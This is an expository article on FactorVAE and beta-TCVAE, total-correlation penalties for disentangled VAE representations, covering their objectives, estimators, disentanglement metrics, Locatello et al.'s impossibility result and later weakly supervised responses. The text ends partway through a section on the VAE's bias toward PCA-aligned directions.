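# FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE: total-correlation penalties for disentangled representations

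## Disentangled representations, variational autoencoders and total correlation

FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE are methods for training a neural network to describe an image by a short list of numbers, each tracking one property of the image, without labels for those properties. Kim and Mnih (2018) introduced FactorVAE in *Disentangling by Factorising*, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced beta-TCVAE in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. Both methods start from an existing kind of network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), and change its training objective to penalize total correlation more heavily. Total correlation measures how strongly the numbers depend on one another. The hope was that making the numbers less dependent would lead them to track properties a person would choose, such as size and position.

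### Disentanglement and independence

In a simple example data set, each picture is 64 × 64 pixels and shows one white square on a black background. The squares differ only in size and horizontal position. These are the data set's factors of variation, the underlying properties in which data points can differ. Each picture has 4,096 pixel values, but two numbers are enough to specify it. A network can compress each picture into a code, and each coordinate of the code is called a latent variable, or latent.

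The code is disentangled if one latent changes with the square's size but stays nearly fixed when it moves, and another changes with its position but stays nearly fixed when it grows. Kim and Mnih use this definition, which they credit to Bengio, Courville and Vincent's *Representation Learning* (2012). Bengio and colleagues worried most about losing information. Invariant features discard whatever is irrelevant to the current task, but it is often impossible to know what later tasks will need, so they advised separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as practical. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) sets a looser standard, requiring only that each factor be recoverable by a simple transformation of the code, ideally one that depends on only a few of its elements. A ten-latent code in which size equals the sum of two latents would meet this standard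 but not Kim and Mnih's. They call their definition simplistic because it doesn't allow for correlated or hierarchical factors, and they think it suits synthetic images better than most realistic data.

Latents are statistically independent if, across the data set, the value of one gives no information about the value of another. Unlike disentanglement, this property does not depend on how the latents relate to the factors. A researcher can therefore test for it without knowing that factors such as size and position exist, so it can serve as a training target when there are no labels.

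Independence and disentanglement can each occur without the other. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *β-VAE* that older techniques such as principal component analysis readily produce independent components, but that these do not generally line up with the factors. Conversely, if the large squares in the data sit mostly on the right, a perfectly disentangled code will have dependent latents, because size and position are themselves dependent. Kim and Mnih connect the two properties by assuming that the factors vary independently. A code that gives each factor its own latent must then have independent latents, so independence is necessary for disentanglement. But independence does not by itself determine the factors, and the main challenge to this work in 2019 began from that gap.

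### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the network that both methods modify. For a single image x it works as follows.

1. An encoder network takes x and outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each latent zⱼ. Together these define a Gaussian distribution over codes, q(z|x).
2. The program draws one code from that distribution by computing zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is standard Gaussian noise. Written this way, z is a smooth function of the encoder's outputs, so gradient-based training can adjust the encoder despite the random step.
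3. A decoder network turns z into a distribution over images, p(x|z). For black-and-white pictures this is a probability of white at every pixel.

The model also has a prior p(z), a distribution that the codes should resemble: a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every latent and no correlation between latents. Training maximizes the following objective, averaged over all images:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

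Here E is the average over codes drawn from q(z|x). The reconstruction term, E[log p(x|z)], is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the original pixels. The KL divergence from one distribution to another is the average, over samples from the first, of the log of the ratio of the first to the second. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. Kingma and Welling derived the expression as a lower bound on log p(x), the log probability that the model assigns to the image. A trained VAE can therefore also generate new images by decoding a z drawn from the prior.

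For Gaussians, the KL term is the sum over latents of ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²). A latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every picture adds nothing to this sum and carries no information about the picture. A latent with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.1 for some picture adds about 2.9 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Training therefore keeps a latent precise only where the precision improves the reconstruction term by more than it increases the KL term.

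### Beta-VAE and its price

Higgins and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, raised that cost. Their beta-VAE multiplies the KL term by a constant β greater than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The beta-VAE objective comes from maximizing reconstruction while holding the KL term below some threshold, with β as the Lagrange multiplier of that constraint. The best β depends on the data and the network, and the beta-VAE paper gives no way to compute it directly. In the examples displayed there, β is 5 for images of chairs, 20 for synthetic faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. In an ordinary VAE trained on the chairs, the latent that altered a chair's width also altered the viewing angle and the style of the legs, whereas beta-VAE had a separate latent for width.

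Reconstructions were also poorer, because the code did not carry fine detail. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes the mechanism as limiting the effective capacity of the latent bottleneck, which also encourages a more factorised code. Higgins and colleagues had hypothesised that this limit, together with the pull towards a prior with independent coordinates, would produce disentangling. Chen and colleagues objected that nobody had made explicit why a heavier KL penalty should have this effect. Explaining it requires breaking the KL term into its parts.

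### Three parts of the KL term

The parts appear when one averages the KL term over the data set. Let q(z) be the aggregated posterior, the distribution of codes obtained by picking one of the N images at random and encoding it. For the pictures of squares, q(z) is the whole cloud of codes with the pictures' identities removed. Let q(zⱼ) be the distribution of one latent within that cloud, and ∏q(zⱼ) the product of these marginals, which is what q(z) would be if the latents were independent. The averaged KL term is

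E[log q(z|x) − log p(z)]

with E now running over images as well as codes. Chen and colleagues add and subtract log q(z) and log ∏q(zⱼ), which changes nothing, and regroup:

E[log q(z|x)/q(z)] + E[log q(z)/∏q(zⱼ)] + E[log ∏q(zⱼ)/p(z)]

The prior is itself a product, p(z) = ∏p(zⱼ), so the last average breaks up latent by latent. The result is an exact identity:

averaged KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

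I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and code, which measures how much the code reduces uncertainty about which image produced it. KL(q(z) ‖ ∏q(zⱼ)) is the total correlation (TC). The remaining sum is the dimension-wise KL.

Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, had already published a coarser version of the identity, which splits the averaged KL into the mutual information and a single remainder, KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)). Kim and Mnih argue from this two-part form. Hoffman and Johnson also measured both parts on a plain VAE trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. With ten latents, the averaged KL was 19.17 nats, of which 10.82 were mutual information and 8.35 the remainder. The mutual information cannot exceed ln 60,000, about 11.0, so it was close to its maximum, and the codes of different images hardly overlapped. TC is only part of the 8.35. This is one small network on one data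 set, but it suggests that most of what β multiplies in a beta-VAE, at least early on, is unrelated to dependence between latents.

Beta-VAE loses detail because its heavier penalty on mutual information forces the codes of different images to overlap, which leaves the decoder less information for reconstructing each one. At β = 4, keeping one more nat of information about the image lowers the objective by 4, so a detail that takes one nat to encode is kept only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 4. Researchers disagreed about whether such a penalty also helps disentangling. InfoGAN, a competing method built on generative adversarial networks, rewards mutual information between the image and some of its latents, while other researchers argued that reducing this information makes codes more compact and better separated.

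Penalizing TC pushes the latents towards independence across the whole distribution of codes, regardless of how much information they carry. Chen and colleagues claim that this penalty explains beta-VAE's success. The dimension-wise KL only keeps the overall distribution of each latent close to the standard Gaussian, which prevents arbitrary scales or shapes.

### Total correlation in numbers

The measure goes back to Satosi Watanabe in 1960. Chen and colleagues think the name unfortunate, because TC registers every kind of statistical dependence, including kinds that leave the ordinary correlation at zero. For Gaussian variables, though, correlation is the only kind of dependence there is, and TC has a closed formula, which Rowe and Day (2019), in *The Sampling Distribution of the Total Correlation for Multivariate Gaussian Random Variables*, state for any number of variables. For two variables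 with correlation ρ it reduces to

TC = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

Suppose that size s and position t in the pictures of squares are independent and Gaussian, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Let one latent equal s and the other equal 0.8s + 0.6t. The second latent also has variance 1, so its correlation with the first is 0.8, and the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.51 nats. If the second latent were t alone, the two latents would be independent and the total correlation would be 0. Both codes determine size and position completely, but the first encodes some of the information about size twice.

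TC is far from linear in the correlation. It is only 0.09 nats at ρ = 0.4 but close to 2 at ρ = 0.99, so a TC penalty most heavily penalizes latents that nearly duplicate each other. In practice the penalty is hard to compute, because a trained model's q(z) is a mixture with one Gaussian per image, and the two-variable formula does not apply to it.

### How the objectives weight the parts

With the identity in hand, the difference between the methods comes down to a few coefficients.

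| Method | Mutual information | Total correlation | Dimension-wise KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beta-VAE | β | β | β |
| Beta-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |

Chen and colleagues wrote an objective with a separate weight for each part of the KL term, but left two of the weights at 1. They had tried removing the mutual information penalty and found no significant difference. Kim and Mnih kept the whole VAE objective and subtracted γ times the total correlation (TC). Since the ordinary KL term already contains TC once, its total weight is 1 + γ. The two objectives are therefore the same when β = 1 + γ, if both methods compute TC exactly. Because TC is never negative, the objective is still a lower bound on log p(x) when β is at least 1, and the model remains a valid generator.

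The proviso matters when comparing published settings. On dSprites, a set of synthetic images of simple shapes, Kim and Mnih got their best average disentanglement score at γ = 40, nominally equivalent to β = 41. Chen and colleagues used β = 6 for beta-TCVAE. The two groups used different networks and estimated TC differently, so a value of β from one paper does not indicate a suitable value of γ for the other. Chen and colleagues describe the two proposals as independent, while Kim and Mnih write that Chen's group built on a preliminary version of theirs.

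### Zero total correlation with a useless code

Kim and Mnih give an example of a useless code with a low total correlation (TC). Suppose the encoder ignores its input and outputs mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every latent for every picture. Then q(z|x) equals the prior for all x, and so does q(z). The coordinates of the prior are independent, so the TC is exactly 0. The mutual information and the dimension-wise KL are also 0, so the code incurs no penalty from these terms for any β or γ. But a large square on the left and a small square on the right yield codes with the same distribution, so the decoder can do no better than output the same grey average for every picture.

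Only the reconstruction term works against this outcome. Low TC is necessary but not sufficient for disentangling independent factors, and it is meaningful only when the code retains information about the image. Kim and Mnih therefore insist on controlling for reconstruction error when comparing methods.

In their second, less extreme case, every latent but one collapses to the prior, so a single latent carries information and the others are pure noise. Noise is independent of everything, so the total correlation is again 0. It stays 0 whether the surviving latent follows size, position, or a blend that rises as the square grows and as it moves to the right. This collapse is not a contrived possibility, since Hoffman and Johnson mention that VAE training tends to prune out many of the latents.

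## How the two methods estimate the penalty, and how their results were scored

Training with either objective requires an estimate of the total correlation (TC) at every step, and the exact value is too expensive to compute. TC is the average of log q(z)/∏q(zⱼ) over codes drawn from q(z), and q(z) is itself an average over all N images:

q(z) = (1/N) Σₙ q(z|xₙ)

To evaluate the aggregate posterior q(z) for one code, a program must encode the whole data set, which for dSprites means 737,280 images. The encoder changes at every training step, so the program would have to repeat this at each one.

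Averaging over a random batch of images takes much less computation, but Kim and Mnih found that even batches of 10,000 gave negative estimates of TC, though a KL divergence cannot be negative. During training, the encoder's Gaussians become narrow and largely stop overlapping. A code drawn for one image then lies far in the tails of the other images' Gaussians, so the estimate of q(z) is close to zero unless the batch includes that image. Estimates of the single-latent distributions q(zⱼ) are much less affected, because Gaussians that are far apart in ten dimensions often overlap in any one of them.

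### FactorVAE's discriminator

FactorVAE uses samples instead of computing q(z). It samples from q(z) by picking a random image, encoding it and drawing a code. To approximate samples from ∏q(zⱼ), it takes a batch of codes and shuffles the values of each latent separately across the batch. Each latent keeps its own distribution, but shuffling removes the dependence between latents, since a shuffled code may combine the size value of one image with the position value of another. The approximation is close if the batch is large enough.

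A second network, the discriminator, receives a code and outputs D(z), its estimate of the probability that the code is real and not shuffled. If real and shuffled codes are equally common, the best possible output is

D(z) = q(z) / (q(z) + ∏q(zⱼ))

It follows that D(z)/(1 − D(z)) equals q(z)/∏q(zⱼ), the ratio inside the definition of TC. A code with D = 0.8, for example, is four times as probable under q(z) as under the product, and contributes ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. Averaging over real codes gives the penalty:

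TC ≈ E[log (D(z)/(1 − D(z)))]

This way of getting a ratio of densities from a classifier is known as the density-ratio trick. Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Draw a batch of images, encode them and sample one code for each.
2. Update the encoder and decoder to increase the VAE objective minus γ times the average of log(D/(1 − D)), leaving the discriminator unchanged.
3. Draw another batch of images, sample their codes and shuffle each latent across the batch.
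4. Update the discriminator to give higher D to the real codes from step 1 and lower D to the shuffled ones.

Kim and Mnih repeated this cycle 300,000 times on dSprites, with batches of 64 images and a six-layer discriminator. Training was stable at this batch size, even with a strong discriminator. Generative adversarial networks, which also train against a discriminator, are often unstable because the distributions of real and generated images hardly overlap. Codes have far fewer dimensions than images, and the distributions of real and shuffled codes do overlap.

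On dSprites, FactorVAE's discriminator consistently underestimated the true TC. But the true TC fell throughout training, and larger values of γ lowered it further, so the discriminator's gradients were good enough to make the latents less dependent.

### Beta-TCVAE's weighted batches

Chen and colleagues kept the batch estimate and repaired it. In their method, minibatch-weighted sampling, the batch that estimates q(z) for a code always includes the image that produced the code. For a batch of M images from a data set of N, the estimate is

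E[log q(z)] ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ log [ (1/(NM)) Σₘ q(zᵢ|xₘ) ]

where zᵢ is a code sampled for image i and both sums run over the batch. A similar formula for each latent gives the marginals, and TC follows by subtraction.

Suppose a data set has 1,000 images whose codes do not overlap, and M is 10. The true q(z) is then one thousandth of the density that a code's own image assigns to it. A random batch would contain that image only about 1% of the time, and would otherwise give an estimate near zero. The weighted formula always includes that image and gives one ten-thousandth of the density. This is too low by a factor of 10, but the factor is the same for every code, so it becomes a constant inside the logarithm and does not affect the gradient.

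Real codes overlap to varying degrees, so the error is not constant in general. Chen and colleagues showed that the estimate of E[log q(z)] is biased downwards. Since TC is a difference between such terms, its estimate could err in either direction. They also derived an estimator that is unbiased for q(z), though still biased for log q(z), and it performed about the same in preliminary experiments. They used large batches to limit the bias, but smaller ones also worked on a set of synthetic faces.

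This method is appealing because it needs no second network and β is the only setting to tune. Kim and Mnih had tried something similar, drawing their codes from the same batch that they used to estimate q(z), and saw roughly the same trade-off between reconstruction and disentanglement as with beta-VAE. They acknowledge that Chen and colleagues later got better disentanglement using samples of this kind.

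### Two scores based on guessing a factor

To compare the methods, researchers also needed a measure of disentanglement. The usual check was to vary one latent, decode the results and see how the image changed. This can expose a failed model, but it is too slow and subjective for comparing hundreds of training runs. Synthetic data sets allow a better measure because their factors are known.

Higgins and colleagues had proposed using a linear classifier's accuracy as the score. A program chooses a factor and generates pairs of images that share its value but vary randomly in every other factor. It encodes both images in each pair, takes the absolute difference in each latent, and averages these differences over many pairs. The classifier then predicts the shared factor from the averages. This is easy with a disentangled code, because the latent for the shared factor has a difference of zero.

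Naming the shared factor can also be easy with a worse code. Suppose a code for the pictures of squares tracks size but ignores position. Pairs that share a size have a difference of zero in the size latent, and pairs that share a position do not, so the classifier can always name the right factor. Similarly, a code that captures every factor but one can get a perfect score. On dSprites, Kim and Mnih found that a beta-VAE with latents for scale and both position coordinates, but none for orientation, scored 100% in a test that left out shape. They also found that the score kept rising as the classifier trained longer.

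Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, uses batches of images that share one factor's value. For each batch, the program divides each latent by its standard deviation over the full data set and finds the one that varies least, which gives one vote linking that latent to the shared factor. After 800 votes, the program matches each latent to the factor it was most often linked to, and the score is the proportion of votes that fit this matching. With K factors, a random guess is right 1/K of the time. For the code that ignores position, the program discards latents that have collapsed to the prior, which leaves only the size latent. Every vote then links that latent to whichever factor the images share, so the score is 50%, no better than chance.

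The FactorVAE score can also fail, giving an entangled code a perfect score, because it depends on which latent varies least when a factor is held fixed and not on how much that latent still varies. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, constructed a code in which each of three latents mixes three independent Gaussian factors. The first latent, for instance, is 0.5 times the first factor plus 0.4 times the second plus 0.5 times the third. Holding the first factor fixed lowers the variance of this latent to 62% of its usual value, and that of the other two only to about 76%, so the first latent wins the vote. The other factors also have consistent winners, so the code scores 1.

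Chen and colleagues instead objected that scores of this type depend on how many images go into each batch. Larger batches raised the scores and narrowed the differences between models. Kim and Mnih had tested their score for such effects and found it much less sensitive than the earlier score.

### The mutual information gap

The score that Chen and colleagues proposed, the mutual information gap (MIG), involves no guessing. For each factor vₖ, it compares the two latents that carry the most information about it:

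MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the latents with the highest and second-highest mutual information with vₖ. H(vₖ) is the factor's entropy, the amount of information needed to specify its value. Dividing by this entropy keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose size and position each take four equally likely values, so each has an entropy of 2 bits. The two best latents for size carry 1.6 and 0.4 bits about it, which gives a gap of 1.2 bits, or 0.6 after division by the entropy. The two best latents for position carry 0.9 bits each, so the gap is 0. The MIG is the average of 0.6 and 0, which is 0.3. Without the subtraction, the same code would score 0.8 for size and 0.45 for position, and these scores would not show that position is spread over two latents.

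Chen and colleagues trained 200 beta-VAEs and ranked them by both the Higgins metric and MIG. The two rankings generally matched for the best models but differed sharply for some others. The model with the largest difference ranked above 75% of the rest by the Higgins metric but only about 26% by MIG. It separated scale, but mixed the position coordinates and used two latents for rotation that mirrored each other. Kim and Mnih found a rank correlation of 0.44 between the Higgins metric and their own score. They considered this fairly high, but it still allows the two metrics to rank many models differently. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) later confirmed in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that metrics do not always agree.

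MIG can be high even when one latent encodes several factors, because it only checks whether each factor has a single latent. For example, if the factors a and b take integer values from 0 to 3, a noiseless latent equal to 4a + b determines both. If the other latents carry no information, the MIG is 1, although the code is completely entangled. Sepliarskaia and colleagues point out that, in general, one-dimensional codes can pass this kind of test.

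Angles cause the opposite problem. A single latent that tracks an angle must jump when the angle completes a full turn, whereas a pair of latents for its sine and cosine changes smoothly. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) encoded four angles this way in eight latents, with no latent mixing two angles. This code scored 1.0 on both the Higgins metric and the FactorVAE score, but 0.0 on MIG. Whether the zero is a fault in MIG depends on what the code is for. Chen and colleagues wanted compact codes and regarded a second informative latent as unnecessary. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that keeping factors apart matters more in practice than giving each one a single latent.

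The rotation factor in dSprites poses another problem because its symmetry depends on the shape, as *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) notes. An ellipse looks the same after half a turn, and a square after a quarter turn. The models that Chen and colleagues trained gave such rotations the same code, which is reasonable because nothing in the image distinguishes them. The missing information still lowers the model's MIG. The 40 rotation values have an entropy of 5.3 bits, and a picture of a square leaves about four of them possible, or 2 bits undetermined. For squares alone, even an ideal latent could score only about 0.6 on rotation.

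### FactorVAE's results in 2018

Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with beta-VAE on dSprites, using the same encoder and decoder for both and ten random seeds for each setting. The dSprites images show a square, an ellipse or a heart and vary in five factors: shape, scale, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. At its best setting, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 on the FactorVAE disentanglement score, compared with 0.73 for beta-VAE at its best setting, and both had a reconstruction error of around 45. This result is the main evidence for their claim that penalizing only TC improves the trade-off between disentanglement and reconstruction.

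A model that captured four of the five factors perfectly and missed shape would score about 0.8, so an average of 0.82 falls well short of full disentanglement. Both methods could find position and scale, but they struggled with rotation, and neither captured shape reliably. The authors attribute the trouble with shape partly to the Gaussian latents, which vary continuously, whereas shape has only three values.

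Shapes3D contains 480,000 colour pictures of an object in a simple room. Its factors are the object's shape and scale, the viewing orientation, and the colours of the floor, wall and object. The two methods' best average scores were similar here, and FactorVAE's advantage was a lower reconstruction error (3515 against 3570). Each method's best run scored 1.00, but across many seeds both had trouble separating shape from scale.

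Kim and Mnih also tested a variant that penalized the distance from q(z) to the prior instead of to the product of its own marginals. This penalty encourages independence too, but it also forces each latent toward a standard Gaussian. Its disentanglement scores on dSprites were somewhat lower, which supports targeting TC specifically. A stabilized version of InfoGAN did much worse and learned only scale, although Kim and Mnih had not tuned its architecture extensively.

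Better disentanglement did not always give a better generative model. Among the best-scoring models on dSprites, the estimated log probability of the data was −51.9 for FactorVAE and −46.1 for beta-VAE, compared with −43.3 for an ordinary VAE. On Shapes3D, FactorVAE scored higher than beta-VAE, at −3520 against −3534.

### Beta-TCVAE's results in 2018

Chen and colleagues used MIG to compare methods on dSprites and on a set of synthetic 3D faces that vary in horizontal angle, vertical angle and lighting. They treated the shapes in dSprites and the identities of the faces as noise, so their scores did not require a model to capture shape, which FactorVAE had failed to capture. Beta-TCVAE generally had the highest median MIG, close to the best score of any method. But the lower half of its runs could still score poorly, and a user without labels could not compute MIG to identify them.

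The best models' scores were much closer together. On dSprites the top MIG was 0.53 for beta-TCVAE and 0.50 for beta-VAE, so beta-TCVAE's advantage was mostly that its runs succeeded more often. MIG ranges from 0 to 1, but codes scoring near 0.5 already appeared to have one latent per factor. Rotation and the noise that a VAE adds to every latent each account for some of the shortfall from 1.

FactorVAE did worse than beta-VAE on dSprites in this comparison, even with twice as many training iterations and a search over penalty weights from 1 to 80. Chen and colleagues used fully connected networks for dSprites and report that FactorVAE performs poorly with them, whereas Kim and Mnih used convolutional networks. This result is therefore weak evidence against FactorVAE in general. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) later found in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that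 FactorVAE scored higher on average than beta-VAE on dSprites and about the same as beta-TCVAE.

The 2018 experiments also tested the idea behind both methods, that lower TC goes with better disentanglement. Chen and colleagues averaged TC and MIG over 40 random initialisations at each value of β. For beta-TCVAE, the values of β with lower average TC had clearly higher average MIG. The relation was weaker for beta-VAE, which also had lower MIG at the same level of TC. That fits the view that beta-VAE's heavier penalty on mutual information does harm. However, these averages cannot show whether the run with the lowest TC at a given β is also the best disentangled.

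The TC penalty works against a disentangled code when the factors are dependent, and another experiment included such factors. Chen and colleagues varied only the two angles of the synthetic faces and drew them from four distributions, two of which made the angles dependent. Uneven sampling lowered the chance of a well-disentangled model, but beta-TCVAE still did better than beta-VAE and InfoGAN in every case. The test was mild because every combination of angles occurred and the most common was only four times as likely as the rarest.

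For images without labelled factors, both groups had to judge by eye. On pictures of chairs, Chen and colleagues found that beta-TCVAE had latents for the four properties that beta-VAE could learn, such as size and viewing angle, and also for the chair's material and the rotation of swivel legs. On photographs of celebrities, they identified 15 attributes, but moustaches shared a latent with glasses, and smiles shared one with shadows.

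## The challenge from Locatello et al. and the replies to it

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that making latents independent, as FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE do, cannot guarantee that the latents match the factors of variation. They then trained more than 12,000 models to see how well these methods work in practice.

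### The impossibility theorem

Suppose that the size s and position t of the white squares are independent and that each has a standard Gaussian distribution. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

u = (s + t)/√2 and v = (t − s)/√2

The variables u and v each have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of t and s, which is 0, so these Gaussian variables are independent. The pair (u, v) therefore has the same distribution as (s, t), and its total correlation (TC) is still 0. But u and v both change when the square grows and when it moves.

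A decoder that receives u and v can undo the rotation and produce the same picture as before. This gives two models of the data, one with a disentangled code and one with an entangled code. The two are equally likely to generate any given picture, and a TC penalty cannot distinguish between them.

The theorem covers any number of factors from two upwards. It requires the factors to be independent and to have a probability density, which leaves out discrete factors such as shape. It assumes nothing about how the factors produce an image. For most distributions a plain rotation is not enough. If s and t are uniform between 0 and 1, for example, their values fill a square, and rotation turns it into a diamond in which u limits the possible values of v. The proof avoids this problem by converting the factors to Gaussians first:

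1. Replace each factor's value with the fraction of the data that lies below it. The results are uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each fraction with the number that has the same fraction of a standard Gaussian below it.
3. Rotate the resulting Gaussians so that every new coordinate depends on every old one.
4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1.

If the factors are uniform, a square with size 0.84 and position 0.5 becomes (1, 0) after step 2, (0.71, −0.71) after the rotation and (0.76, 0.24) at the end. Across the data set, the new numbers are again uniform and independent, but each depends on both size and position. Infinitely many rotations have this effect, so there are infinitely many such entangled codes.

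A method trained only on images therefore cannot determine which model produced them, and a code that is disentangled with respect to one model is entangled with respect to the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) notes that this result holds even with unlimited images. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had reached a similar conclusion in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent signals from a nonlinear mixture. The 2019 proof added an explicit way to build a code in which every latent mixes every factor.

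Disentangling may still work in practice, since a network could learn s and t more readily than u and v for reasons unrelated to TC. The theorem shows that success depends on such inductive biases, which must favour codes that match the data's factors.

### The study of 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing methods had suitable biases by comparing six of them: beta-VAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE, AnnealedVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. AnnealedVAE gradually raises the capacity of the code, and DIP-VAE penalizes covariance between latents. They trained each method on seven data sets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds per strength. The data sets included dSprites, Shapes3D and three harder versions of dSprites, one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* as backgrounds. They used the same convolutional architecture and ten latents for every model, and evaluated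 the results with six metrics, including the FactorVAE score and the mutual information gap (MIG).

The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in scores. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. In many cases, differences between seeds were large enough for a run at a poor setting to outscore a run at a good one.

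This variation is a serious problem for a user without labels, who has to choose one run. Locatello et al. checked whether they could identify the good runs from the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full VAE objective or the estimated TC, and found no clear pattern. The relation Chen et al. found between average TC and average MIG evidently does not help much in choosing a single run.

Another option is to tune the penalty on a labelled data set and reuse the setting elsewhere. With the same data set and metric but a new seed, the chosen setting matched or beat a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the metric changed too.

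The penalty applies to codes sampled from the encoder's Gaussians, but researchers usually use the mean of each Gaussian as the code. The study also found that as the penalty grew stronger, TC generally fell for sampled codes but generally rose for mean codes. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, because it directly penalizes covariance between the means.

Encoder noise can produce this difference. Suppose the means of two latents have a correlation of 0.9 and a variance of 0.1 each, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.9 to each latent. The sampled latents then have a correlation of 0.09. The Gaussian formula gives a TC of about 0.004 nats for the samples and 0.83 nats for the means. The study used this formula, so its TC measurements capture only linear dependence, but average mutual information between latents showed largely the same pattern.

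Five of the six metrics correlated with one another, strongly on most versions of dSprites and mildly on the other data sets. The exception was Modularity, which measures whether each latent depends on at most one factor.

Advocates of disentanglement had also expected it to make later learning more data-efficient. To test this, Locatello et al. trained classifiers to predict the factors from each code, then divided the classifiers' accuracy with 100 training examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. Locatello et al. advise caution because few of their models were reliably disentangled, and better ones might give a different result.

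They also list other limits. The images were mostly synthetic, with a few independent factors, and the study covered only one architecture. The penalty strengths were fixed in advance, so a method might have done better with other values. Beta-TCVAE ran with batches of 64 images where Chen and colleagues had used 2,048, although Chen's group had found that small batches did little harm. The study is therefore good evidence that none of these objectives is reliable under ordinary shared settings, but weaker evidence about how well each could do if tuned separately.

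### Adding a little supervision

One response was to allow a few labels. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained over 52,000 models on four data sets and assumed that someone had labelled the factors in 100 or 1,000 images. For dSprites, 100 images are about 0.01% of the data. MIG computed on 100 labelled images ranked the models much as MIG and most other metrics did on a large test set, so a user could train many models without labels and then use the labelled images to pick a good one. The FactorVAE score cannot be used this way because it requires new images in which one factor stays fixed.

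Selection still worked with cruder labels, when the authors grouped each factor's values into at most five bins or gave each label a 10% chance of being random. Selection suffered more when they labelled only two of the factors, so they recommend labelling many factors coarsely over labelling a few precisely. Training with the 100 labels, through an extra term in the objective, gave better results than using them only for selection.

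Other researchers replaced factor labels with information about pairs of images. Chen and Batmanghelich (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities*, had a user mark whether two examples were similar with respect to a chosen factor, and reported substantially better disentanglement. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, trained models on pairs of images that shared some factors but not others, as two nearby video frames might, without any annotation of which factors had changed.

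Such pairs rule out the rotated code. If two squares differ only in size, the latent for position is the same in both, whereas u and v both differ. A model with the rotated code would therefore predict the wrong distribution of pairs, even though it predicts the right distribution of single images. The authors proved that any model matching the distribution of pairs must be disentangled, up to reordering and rescaling of the latents. The proof assumes:

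- continuous, independent factors that a smooth, invertible function turns into images;
- unlimited data and a known, fixed number of changed factors;
- enough variety in which factors stay the same to tell each factor from the rest.

Their practical method no longer requires knowing how many factors changed. It encodes both images and measures the KL divergence between the two Gaussians for each latent. It treats latents with small divergences as shared and averages them across the pair, so the model can store only one value of each for both images.

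This method clearly outperformed the unsupervised ones, including FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE. It usually worked best at β = 1, the ordinary VAE weighting, so heavier penalties were mostly unnecessary with pairs. The reconstruction loss also became a usable guide for choosing a run without labels. Models with a lower loss learned an abstract reasoning task more efficiently, though only when training examples were few, which partly answers the negative result of 2019. However, the pairs were artificial, made by resampling factors in data sets whose factors were known, so they had the required structure by design.

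### The hidden bias of VAEs

Some VAEs trained without labels learn latents that line up with the factors, which the theorem leaves unexplained. If the objective were the same for a code and its rotations, this would almost never happen. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traced the alignment to the encoder's diagonal posterior, a choice made for convenience. The encoder's Gaussians have no correlations between latents, so they can stretch along the axes but cannot tilt. If they could tilt, rotating the code would leave the VAE objective unchanged.

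The effect comes from the noise that a VAE adds to each latent. Suppose that a small change in latent j moves the picture by Lⱼ per unit, measured as a distance in pixel space. With two latents, noise of sizes σ₁ and σ₂ adds an average squared error of about

σ₁²L₁² + σ₂²L₂²

The KL term penalizes small σ through −ln σ₁ − ln σ₂, so a given KL penalty fixes the product σ₁σ₂. For that product, the smallest possible error is 2σ₁σ₂L₁L₂, so training favours codes with a small L₁L₂.

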